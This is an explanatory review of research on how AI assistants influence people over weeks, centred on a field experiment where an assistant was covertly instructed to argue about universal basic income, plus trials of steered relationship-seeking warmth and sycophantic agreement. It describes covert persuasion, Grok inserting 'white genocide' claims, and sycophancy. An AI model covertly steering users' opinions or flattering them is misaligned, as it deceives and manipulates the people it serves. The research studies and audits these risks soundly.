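Follow-ups to a single conversation don't measure what a second conversation would add. Suppose one conversation moves people by 10 points and 4 points remain after a month, when they have another conversation on the same subject. If the second works as well as the first, they will be 14 points from where they started. If it moves them by only 2 points because they have heard the arguments before, they will be at 6, and if the repetition annoys them, they could end up below 4. The follow-up data from the first conversation are the same in all three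 cases. Even if the full 10 points lasted, a second conversation might add nothing, because the first may already have had all the effect that such conversations can have.

Some participants in these studies had more than one conversation, but this did not test repetition because the issue changed each time. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the second conversation was about an issue from a different set, and people who had several sessions with the expert persuaders or the AI systems they were compared with discussed a different issue in each session within a study. To measure what repetition adds, researchers need to follow people with one exposure and people with many over the same weeks, as one multi-week trial of AI designed to form a personal bond with its users has done.

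The persuaders were also strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that much persuasion by text happens within existing relationships, which can make messages unusually effective. Its participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

Finally, the researchers arranged all of these conversations, so the results don't show how often such conversations would happen unprompted. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee warned that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot on a survey platform may be more open to new arguments than voters in a real campaign, who are distracted or cynical.

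## A field experiment on covert persuasion in everyday use

Velez and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant could shift people's opinions during everyday use, rather than in conversations arranged by researchers. They built a general-purpose assistant, gave it to 3,160 registered voters in the United States, and instructed some copies to argue for one side of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, users' opinions had moved 0.034 SD towards the side their assistant argued. In a separate group, one open argument with a chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

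The researchers were imitating something an AI company could do. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to spot, but a company that changed its chatbot's instructions more subtly might influence millions of people without their noticing.

### How the experiment worked

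In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. About half of those in the main experiment were Democrats and 16% were Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in those states. The platform worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice chat and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI could ask it to summarize their preferences, then upload the summary to personalize the new assistant from the start.

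For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing small paid tasks on it, such as planning a trip or checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided the active users into three groups. A control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. Another 632 also kept it, but had one overtly persuasive conversation at the end. The remaining 1,422, the covert group, used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.

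They chose UBI to give the assistant a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs, bills and automation. The assistant argued against each person's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side if they had none, so 903 people got the case against UBI and 519 the case for it. An effect in this experiment therefore means movement towards whichever side the assistant took, not a rise in support for UBI.

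The assistant was instructed to watch for conversations about money, work, taxes or poverty and to add one or two sentences about UBI where they fitted. The instruction included the line "Raise it at most once per conversation, briefly", and the assistant was to leave the subject alone if no opening arose. A second model checked each mention. If a mention in a reply's closing paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

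Participants earned $4 for each of the eight weeks in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. A weekly survey included one question about UBI. The final survey had three questions, about UBI in general, a payment of $1,500 a month, and a guaranteed income for all citizens. Participants then talked to a chatbot embedded in the survey, which argued against the view of people in the single-conversation group and chatted with everyone else about autumn. Afterwards they answered the three questions again. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so differences in dropout between groups are unlikely to explain the results.

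### A small effect and a large one

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the three-question index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (yes or no) | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument in a persuasive conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

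The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant because they preregistered a one-sided test, which counts movement in only one direction and so requires less evidence to reach significance. A two-sided test would put the effect at the usual threshold. On the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the covert persuasion may not have changed any votes in a hypothetical referendum. The interval for the overt conversation runs from about 17 to 25 points.

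The weekly surveys showed no growth in the gap between the covert group and the others. Across seven of them, the gap stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD and never differed significantly from zero. Each estimate's margin of error (0.03 to 0.04 SD) is about the size of the entire final effect, so the surveys could have detected a rapid build-up but not a slow one.

The comparison in the table also somewhat favors the overt conversation, because participants reported their views minutes after it but often days or weeks after a covert argument. In earlier experiments on policy opinions, 36% to 57% of a conversation's effect remained after about a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would drop to between 0.13 and 0.21 SD, which is still four to six times the covert effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert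 effect was so small, so they did not measure how long either effect lasted.

### Receiving the argument

Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it helps explain the result. It is hard to get people to receive a message from a chatbot that must first attract its audience. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each conversation raised support for a policy by 5 percentage points, showing the advertisement to 1,000 people would gain less than half a supporter on average.

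An everyday assistant already has users, but it can persuade them about a topic only when that topic comes up. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested economic topics on the home page. They made both changes for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

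The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Participants averaged about 65 conversations each, so if the mentions had been spread evenly, roughly 90% of people would have seen at least one. The actual share was 60% because some people gave the assistant many openings and others gave it none.

The assistant did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned the topic. When assigned to oppose UBI, it often described the policy's supposed benefits first and then expressed some doubt. By the researchers' stricter count, participants averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and more than half of the covert group had none. Participants who had at least one such conversation averaged between two and three.

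The treatment lasted eight weeks, but most people received very little repetition. A user might hear a two-sentence argument once in August and again in September, whereas Cacioppo and Petty's students heard the same message up to five times in a row. The flat weekly results show that this instruction did not produce rapid cumulative influence, but not what would happen if an assistant returned to the same argument every few days.

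### Why rarity is not the whole explanation

The covert group moved by an average of 0.034 SD, less than it would have if the covert arguments had been as persuasive as the overt conversation and only rarer. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of these additional people had moved by 0.36 SD, as in the overt conversation, the group average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD.

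The same numbers give the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who heard an argument because of the group they were in:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

(The rounded figures give 0.067.) The confidence interval runs from zero to 0.136, so even its upper end is well below 0.36. The covert arguments were rare, which roughly halved their effect, and those that did reach users were about a fifth as powerful as the overt conversation. Together, these two differences account for the tenfold gap.

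Some people who never saw a clear argument did see a hedged mention of UBI, and the calculation assumes those mentions had no effect. If the mentions also moved opinions in the intended direction, the true complier effect is a little lower than 0.068, and the rarity of clear arguments is an even less complete explanation.

The effect was likely weaker partly because the assistant wrote less about UBI. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words on the subject, a quarter as many as an overt one, and they came while the user was thinking about something else. The user usually had no reason to reply to these remarks, so the assistant had little chance to answer objections.

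The assistant's hedging may also have contributed. Covert persuasion moved initial opponents of UBI, who got the case for it, by 0.057 SD, and initial supporters, who got the case against it, by 0.022 SD. Supporters were not especially hard to persuade, since the overt conversation moved them by 0.42 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for opponents. They may have moved less under covert persuasion because the assistant raised UBI less often with them and hedged more when arguing against it.

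Forgetting could explain some of the rest. About 24% of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening for UBI within a day of finishing the final survey. Among them, the difference between the covert group and the others was 0.099 SD, and the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Among respondents who had such a conversation within seven days, the complier effect was 0.087 SD. Fading would produce this pattern, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

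#### More openings, but no larger effect

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who gave the assistant more openings to bring up UBI shifted their views more. Because people partly determined how many arguments they heard, the researchers replayed each person's conversations from before the treatment with the hidden instruction switched on. The share of replies that brought up UBI predicted how many openings that person would provide later.

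Covert users with more predicted openings did go on to have more persuasive conversations, with an average of 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third. But they were not persuaded more. For each one-SD increase in predicted openings, the estimated effect changed by −0.003 SD (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

The researchers suggest that a brief mention is a weak treatment. They may be right, but this test can't establish that extra mentions add nothing. The average effect was so small that, even if influence were exactly proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference well within the interval.

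#### The social media experiment

A weak assistant could also have produced these results, but an earlier experiment by the researchers makes this less likely. In late July, before the UBI treatment began, they randomly assigned all 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the assistant. One argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other presented both sides. They then paid participants to discuss social media with their assigned version.

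Opinions on a five-question index moved 0.168 SD towards the favourable side. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, about 60% of the original. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero after nine weeks. So the assistant, when given a hidden instruction, could change people's opinions if they talked about the relevant subject, and some of the change lasted for several weeks.

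Velez and colleagues describe the two sets of instructions as equivalent, but the texts they published differ in important ways. The social media instructions were to make the affirmative case with the strongest evidence available, leave out harms, and steer the discussion back if the user raised one. They had no limit of one or two sentences. The experiment is good evidence that the platform and its models could persuade people, but it doesn't show that the much milder UBI instruction could have done so if people had talked about UBI more.

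Other tests suggest that the models were capable enough to persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. However, only 28% of participants in the field experiment switched to Claude during the treatment, so its result depends mainly on DeepSeek.

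### How often politics comes up

UBI was easy to work into a conversation. On the experimental platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. An assistant with a hidden view on abortion would therefore have had far fewer chances to express it.

Figures for commercial assistants depend on how politics is defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) also counts public policy and social issues, and reports 5.75% for one week in September. The same analysis puts elections and voting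 at 0.51%, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for at about 0.01%.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations with several chatbots. Zu's definition of political content includes dealings with government agencies. In the political conversations, most users wanted information or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. The full set of conversations came from people who had agreed to release them or had shared them publicly, so the percentage may not apply to users in general.

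A small share of conversations can still involve a substantial share of people. If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, someone who has 65 conversations in eight weeks, like the average participant in the covert group, has up to a 28% chance of having at least one about elections. The share of users would be lower if a few enthusiasts accounted for most of the election talk, which seems likely.

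The rate also rises around elections. Free Systems estimates that holding a primary raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. The increase before the general election was much larger. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. That is around ten times the September rate, which Velez and colleagues had used to argue that such conversations are rare.

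Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in contests that get little attention, including judicial elections and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Voters tend to have weak opinions about those contests, and the conversations take place shortly before the vote, so any influence has little time to fade. An average over eight ordinary weeks in August and September could miss most of the opportunity for influence.

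### Suspicion and its commercial cost

Participants noticed the covert persuasion, at least slightly. Compared with the control group, they rated the platform 0.128 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.120 SD higher on seeming biased. Each of these differences is over three times the size of the shift in their opinions about UBI. They were also less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, both by 0.113 SD. All four differences are between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and are only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

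Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers by covertly persuading them, but their data on actual use don't show such a loss. People in the covert group sent about 4 fewer messages each over the whole period, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. However, the researchers paid everyone to keep having conversations, which gave participants a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have and may have hidden a real effect.

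Users would probably notice bolder persuasion more and like it less. People who had the overt conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher on bias, than people who chatted about autumn did. The researchers also took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. The gap was 0.76 SD when the overt reply brought up UBI and disappeared when it didn't, so the argument about UBI seems to have made the replies less appealing.

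However, users don't always object to an adviser that misleads them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people who consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly 5 to 8 times, yet 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful.

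The people in that experiment had asked for advice on the decision the AI was trying to influence, so they expected a recommendation. The UBI assistant, by contrast, had to change the subject and limit itself to a passing remark. Covert persuasion may therefore be stronger and harder to notice when users ask for help with a choice, such as how to vote on a ballot measure, than when the assistant has to introduce the topic.

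A company would also have to hide the persuasion from outsiders. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's slant has to appear in its replies, so auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. This would work best for detecting a change that affects every user. An instruction that depends on each user's existing views, like the one in this experiment, would be harder to detect unless the auditors posed as users with different opinions.

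### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger persuasive AI poses to democracy. Their case is strong for the scenario they tested, because they measured both effects on the same issue, with the same questions and people from the same pool, so differences between studies can't explain the gap. Some of their choices also favoured the covert assistant. They picked a topic on which opinions are easy to change, paid people to keep talking and added features that encouraged economic conversations. They would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

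Similar gaps occur outside AI. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey would carry over to an advertisement on YouTube. The median estimate was 14%, and individual estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. In the field experiment, the covert effect was about 9% of the overt one.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that AI's persuasive power in studies does not translate into the real world at all. The field experiment, which appeared a week later, doesn't support so broad a claim, because it tested only one mild instruction on one issue for eight weeks. A company willing to take more risks could have its assistant raise the subject more often, argue for longer, or draw on biased sources. It could also train the model to be persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues found makes a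 considerable difference. Each of these might increase the effect, and most would make the persuasion easier to detect. Nobody has yet measured how quickly persuasion would grow relative to suspicion.

Participants also knew they were in a study, and the consent form warned them they might see persuasive information, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. Even a shift of 1 percentage point, if it is real, could decide a close election, provided enough voters used the same assistant and it pushed them all in the same direction. But the experiment pushed supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions, so its result doesn't translate directly into a change in the overall vote.

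The largest gap in the evidence on long-term use is the effect of familiarity. Chen and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would "very likely become more persuasive over time as users come to trust them". By the end of the field experiment, participants had used the assistant for about twelve weeks, long enough to form some habits but short compared with years of daily use. Those who had trusted the platform before the treatment moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who had not trusted it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

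The main comparison can't answer the question because no group heard the familiar assistant argue openly about UBI. That assistant made only brief, covert arguments, and the long, open conversation was with a chatbot embedded in the final survey. The social media experiment comes closest, since the assistant argued at length on an assigned subject. But participants had used it for only about three weeks, its aim was hidden, and no group discussed social media with a chatbot they had never used.

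To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could randomly assign people to have the same openly persuasive conversation with either the assistant they had used for months or a new one. If the familiar assistant persuaded people more, one-off survey experiments would underestimate the effect of a persuasive conversation with a familiar assistant, even if they overestimate how often such conversations happen.

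## Multi-week trials that vary how warm or agreeable the AI is

An assistant's manner might also give it more influence over time, whatever it argues for. Researchers have tested this in two trials, one varying how much the AI behaved like a friend and the other how readily it agreed with the user. Most of the results concern attachment to the AI and reliance on its advice. One result concerns the belief that AI systems are conscious, which is the closest either trial comes to measuring cumulative influence on what people think.

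In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions of the same model, ranging from formal and distant to strongly relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version acted as if it wanted a personal bond. It joked, showed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, and varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. In a second study, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey five weeks later.

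### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth by altering the model's internal calculations, so that they could set the dose in equal steps, as in a drug trial. The usual method is to give the chatbot a written instruction to be warm, but nobody can say whether "fairly friendly" is half as strong as "very friendly", and participants can sometimes persuade the chatbot to ignore the instruction.

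While a language model composes a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 10,000 prompts, using contrasts between relationship-seeking and distant behaviour. They then multiplied it by a number, λ, to set its strength:

adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

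Suppose the original numbers are 2, 5 and 1, and the vector is 1, −2 and 0. With λ at 0.5, the adjusted numbers are 2.5, 4 and 1. With λ at −1, they are 1, 7 and 1, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. With λ at 0, the numbers stay the same. Real models use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The five versions in the trial had λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Equal steps in λ may not produce equal steps in the warmth that people notice, so the researchers checked this with 297 other participants. Ratings of how warm, sociable and human-like the AI seemed rose steadily with λ, and its replies did not become noticeably less coherent. However, this check covers only averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering works on average but varies in strength from one sample to the next and is unreliable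 for many behaviours. A participant assigned to λ = 0.5 may therefore have met a warmer AI on some days than on others, which would tend to blur the differences between the five groups.

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is small and old by current standards. To relate its settings to commercial products, Kirk and colleagues had another AI rate how relationship-seeking 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 were, on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama with λ at 0.28, and scores had been rising by almost one point a year.

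### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues asked whether the same split could develop with a friendly AI. They measured liking after every conversation by asking people how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

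In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below zero) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. Participants rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month.

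Stopping after one session would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's reactions to single interactions, when a friendly manner is most appealing.

Separation distress, a measure of attachment, was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. The gap between the warmest and coldest versions widened by about 1.2 points a week, or less than 4 points between the first and last weekly surveys, and this widening was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

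The rise in distress came mainly from the final week, which makes it harder to interpret. The question was about a weekend without the AI in the first three weeks, but in the fourth the conversations were ending for good. Participants might have reported more distress even if their attachment had not changed since the first week, and the increase might be larger for people losing an AI they liked more. The researchers could have separated growing attachment from the prospect of loss by telling some participants that they would keep their access.

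That question doesn't affect the finding about future AI companionship. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship or emotional support from an AI than people who had used the cold ones (interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their answers before the trial. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised the rating by 7.4 points. In the single-conversation study, neither difference was detectable at the follow-up.

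#### How many people showed the split

Kirk and colleagues calculated each person's own trends because averages could hide or exaggerate the split, since the people who liked the AI less might not be the ones who missed it more. Liking and distress both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 19%. Another 13% liked the AI more and missed it less. The remaining 23% liked it less and missed it more, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 20 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Comparing a warm AI that discussed personal matters with a cold one that discussed politics, they estimate one more for every 12.

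These categories depend only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell from 90 to 88 and whose distress rose from 5 to 8 would count as showing signs of dependency, despite enjoying the AI and hardly missing it. The final week's jump in distress probably moved some people into this category. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative than the 23%, because both groups went through the same final week. However, if a warm AI starts with higher ratings, those ratings have further to fall.

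In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) treats relationship-seeking as one of three ways AI can influence people, along with deception and persuasion, and describes the pattern as addiction-like. Kirk and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, are more cautious. They note that severe addiction involves pursuing something despite harm, which they did not find in this general population, and that larger doses typically make addictions worse.

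### The middle dose had the largest effect

In the trial, engagement, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at the largest dose (λ = 1). Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people can feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that gushes or describes its own childhood may seem false in a way that a moderately friendly one does not. Garbled replies are a less likely explanation, given the earlier check on coherence.

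Given this curve, a trial that compared only λ = 1 with an unaltered model would have underestimated how large the effect can be at lower values. The typical 2025 model, at 0.28, was already closer to the peak than to the unaltered Llama, and models were becoming warmer.

The belief that AI systems really are conscious rose steadily with λ, up to the warmest version, even though people liked that version less than the moderate one. How much people like an AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes their beliefs.

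#### The goodbye test

People may say they will miss an AI without caring much, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how participants behaved. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay.

About 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so, so the choice seems to partly reflect attachment. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm AI but also fairly common with the coldest version, and on average the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly.

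The researchers suspect that people were curious how such a formal system would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people must also have said goodbye out of politeness, since 28% of people in the other study said goodbye after a single session.

### No detectable effect on wellbeing

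Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. People using the warm and cold versions differed by −0.02 SD on emotional health (interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 SD on social health (−0.04 to 0.13). A month with the warmer AI therefore made no large difference to either score, although effects of up to about a tenth of an SD remain possible.

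Conversations briefly improved people's mood, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.17). This may mean that the personal conversations did some harm, that the political ones did some good, or that thinking about one's problems every weekday is unpleasant regardless of who is listening.

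### A month against a single conversation

At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious than people who had used the cold ones. The gap was 4.9 points on a 100-point scale that combined questions about whether AI is truly conscious, has emotions, is aware of its own existence, and feels hurt by insults or pleased by thanks. In the single-conversation study, the gap was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most people in the month-long trial still thought AI was not conscious.

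Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalise from one AI to AI systems as a whole. Judging by the published p-values, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 4.9 and 0.9. But the two studies differed in more than the number of conversations.

Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the AI, but not to a study. People who take on a month of daily conversations may have more free time, or more interest in AI, than people who take part in a single session. Each study's measured difference between warm and cold versions is still valid on its own, because assignment within the study was random. Comparing the two differences is misleading only if the two groups would have reacted differently to the same warmth, which is possible because they may have had different expectations of AI.

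The goodbye rates of 44% and 28% are harder to compare because each is the total for a different study. Any difference in how polite, curious or busy the two sets of people were would directly affect the comparison.

The timing of the surveys is a bigger problem for the consciousness result. People in the month-long trial answered on the last day of their conversations, while those in the other study answered five weeks after their only conversation. The month-long trial's result therefore includes any short-lived effects of the latest conversations, which would have faded before the other study's survey.

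Suppose a single conversation produced the full gap of 4.9 points and 40% of it remained five weeks later, as in some of the experiments on policy opinions. The follow-up would then have found a gap of about 2 points. The reported p-value (0.403) implies a margin of error of up to about 2 points around the estimate of 0.9, so a true gap of 2 points is within range. In that case, the later conversations would only have maintained the first one's effect. The result is therefore consistent with either a belief that builds up with repetition or one that forms at once and fades without further contact.

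Kirk and colleagues also measured this belief only once, at the end, so the 4.9 points are a difference between groups, not a rise from where people started. Part of that difference could come from the cold versions lowering people's belief that AI is conscious.

### An AI that agrees

An AI can agree with users without being warm, though the two often go together. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement on its own in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned US adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed the user's views and reasoning, a challenging AI that questioned them, a neutral AI, or no AI. Their analysis covers 1,364 people.

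Participants who used an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. All three AIs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had the same instructions about tone and style, and kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants chose from 16 personal topics, each about something questionable they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers picked these topics because automatic approval could be harmful, so the results may overstate the effect of sycophancy in everyday conversations about recipes or spreadsheets.

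Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but in the sycophantic group this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19, where d is the difference in standard deviations). After three weeks, the sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social interactions (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70; d = 0.20), but they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03).

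Both effects are small, and the evidence for them is moderate. Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance, and only the preference for advice changed. Sycophantic AI did not detectably affect how well people felt other humans understood them, how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The researchers had also planned to measure satisfaction with social life, but only as an exploratory outcome.

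The researchers think the shift in advice-seeking came from feeling understood by the AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the shift, but finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48% and a better mood for 34%. These add up to more than 100%, so the explanations must overlap. The researchers also didn't randomise how understood people felt, so some other reaction to the AI could have produced both that feeling and the wish for its advice.

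Ibrahim and colleagues also ran single-conversation experiments. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). These effects are about as large as those in the three-week trial. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but there is no sign that 12 conversations had a much larger effect than one.

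In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three AIs, and 55% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the choice reflects first impressions, which in the other trial overstated the lasting appeal of warmth. The appeal of agreement may last longer, since participants in the three-week trial kept rating the sycophantic AI as more helpful than the others, and their mood after conversations stayed level or declined only slightly.

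### Which effects grew

Both research teams measured people repeatedly, so they could distinguish a constant difference between participant groups from one that grew or shrank over time. The table shows how the difference changed for the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Groups compared | How the gap changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | Warm and cold AI | Steady, averaging 14 points |
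| Preferring the AI's advice to that of friends and family | Sycophantic and neutral AI | Steady, averaging 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Finding the AI engaging | Warm and cold AI | Shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Separation distress | Warm and cold AI | Grew slightly |
| Reliance on the AI | Personal and political topics | Grew from 7.2 points to 10.1 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | Personal and political topics | Grew from 4.2 points to 9.3 |
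| Feeling understood by the AI | Sycophantic and neutral AI | Grew |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Warm and cold AI | Shrank slightly |

The shift in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found was already present at the first weekly survey and did not grow afterward, so it provides no evidence that sycophancy becomes more influential with each conversation. The sense that a warm AI is a friend also formed within a week. People had already had four or five conversations before that first survey, however, so an effect could have built up over those few days and then stopped.

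It is also unclear whether these steady gaps would have lasted if the conversations had stopped, because neither research team had some participants stop talking to the AI while continuing to survey them.

Reliance and self-disclosure grew most clearly over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, compared with people who discussed policy, those who discussed their own lives increasingly wanted the AI's help between sessions or acted on what it told them. Policy debates offer less advice to act on, which could explain the initial gap but not why it widened. The AI's manner didn't cause this growth, since the comparison is between topics.

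The two trials found opposite trends in how understood participants felt. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the feeling rose over three weeks in both the sycophantic and the neutral group, and rose faster with the sycophantic AI, even though the AI remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it fell by 1.7 points a week across all five versions of the AI, and fell faster with the warmer ones. Differences in how the trials measured the feeling may explain part of this. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation about a personal dilemma, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, combined the answer with feelings of connection, and had half their participants discuss politics. Warmth and agreement may also have different effects, because a warm AI talks about its own supposed feelings while an agreeable one keeps endorsing the user's.

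*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compares empathetic and non-empathetic chatbots that coached people on physical activity. Ratings of the chatbot's empathy and sincerity tended to rise from week to week, although neither trend quite reached statistical significance, and the empathetic style had no strong effects. The researchers suggest that continued contact builds rapport, but without a clear difference between the two styles, the rise could also come from people getting used to the questions or the coaching.

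### Effects that every version shares

The null results for wellbeing and time spent with others come from comparing one kind of AI with another, so using an AI of any kind might still affect people's social lives.

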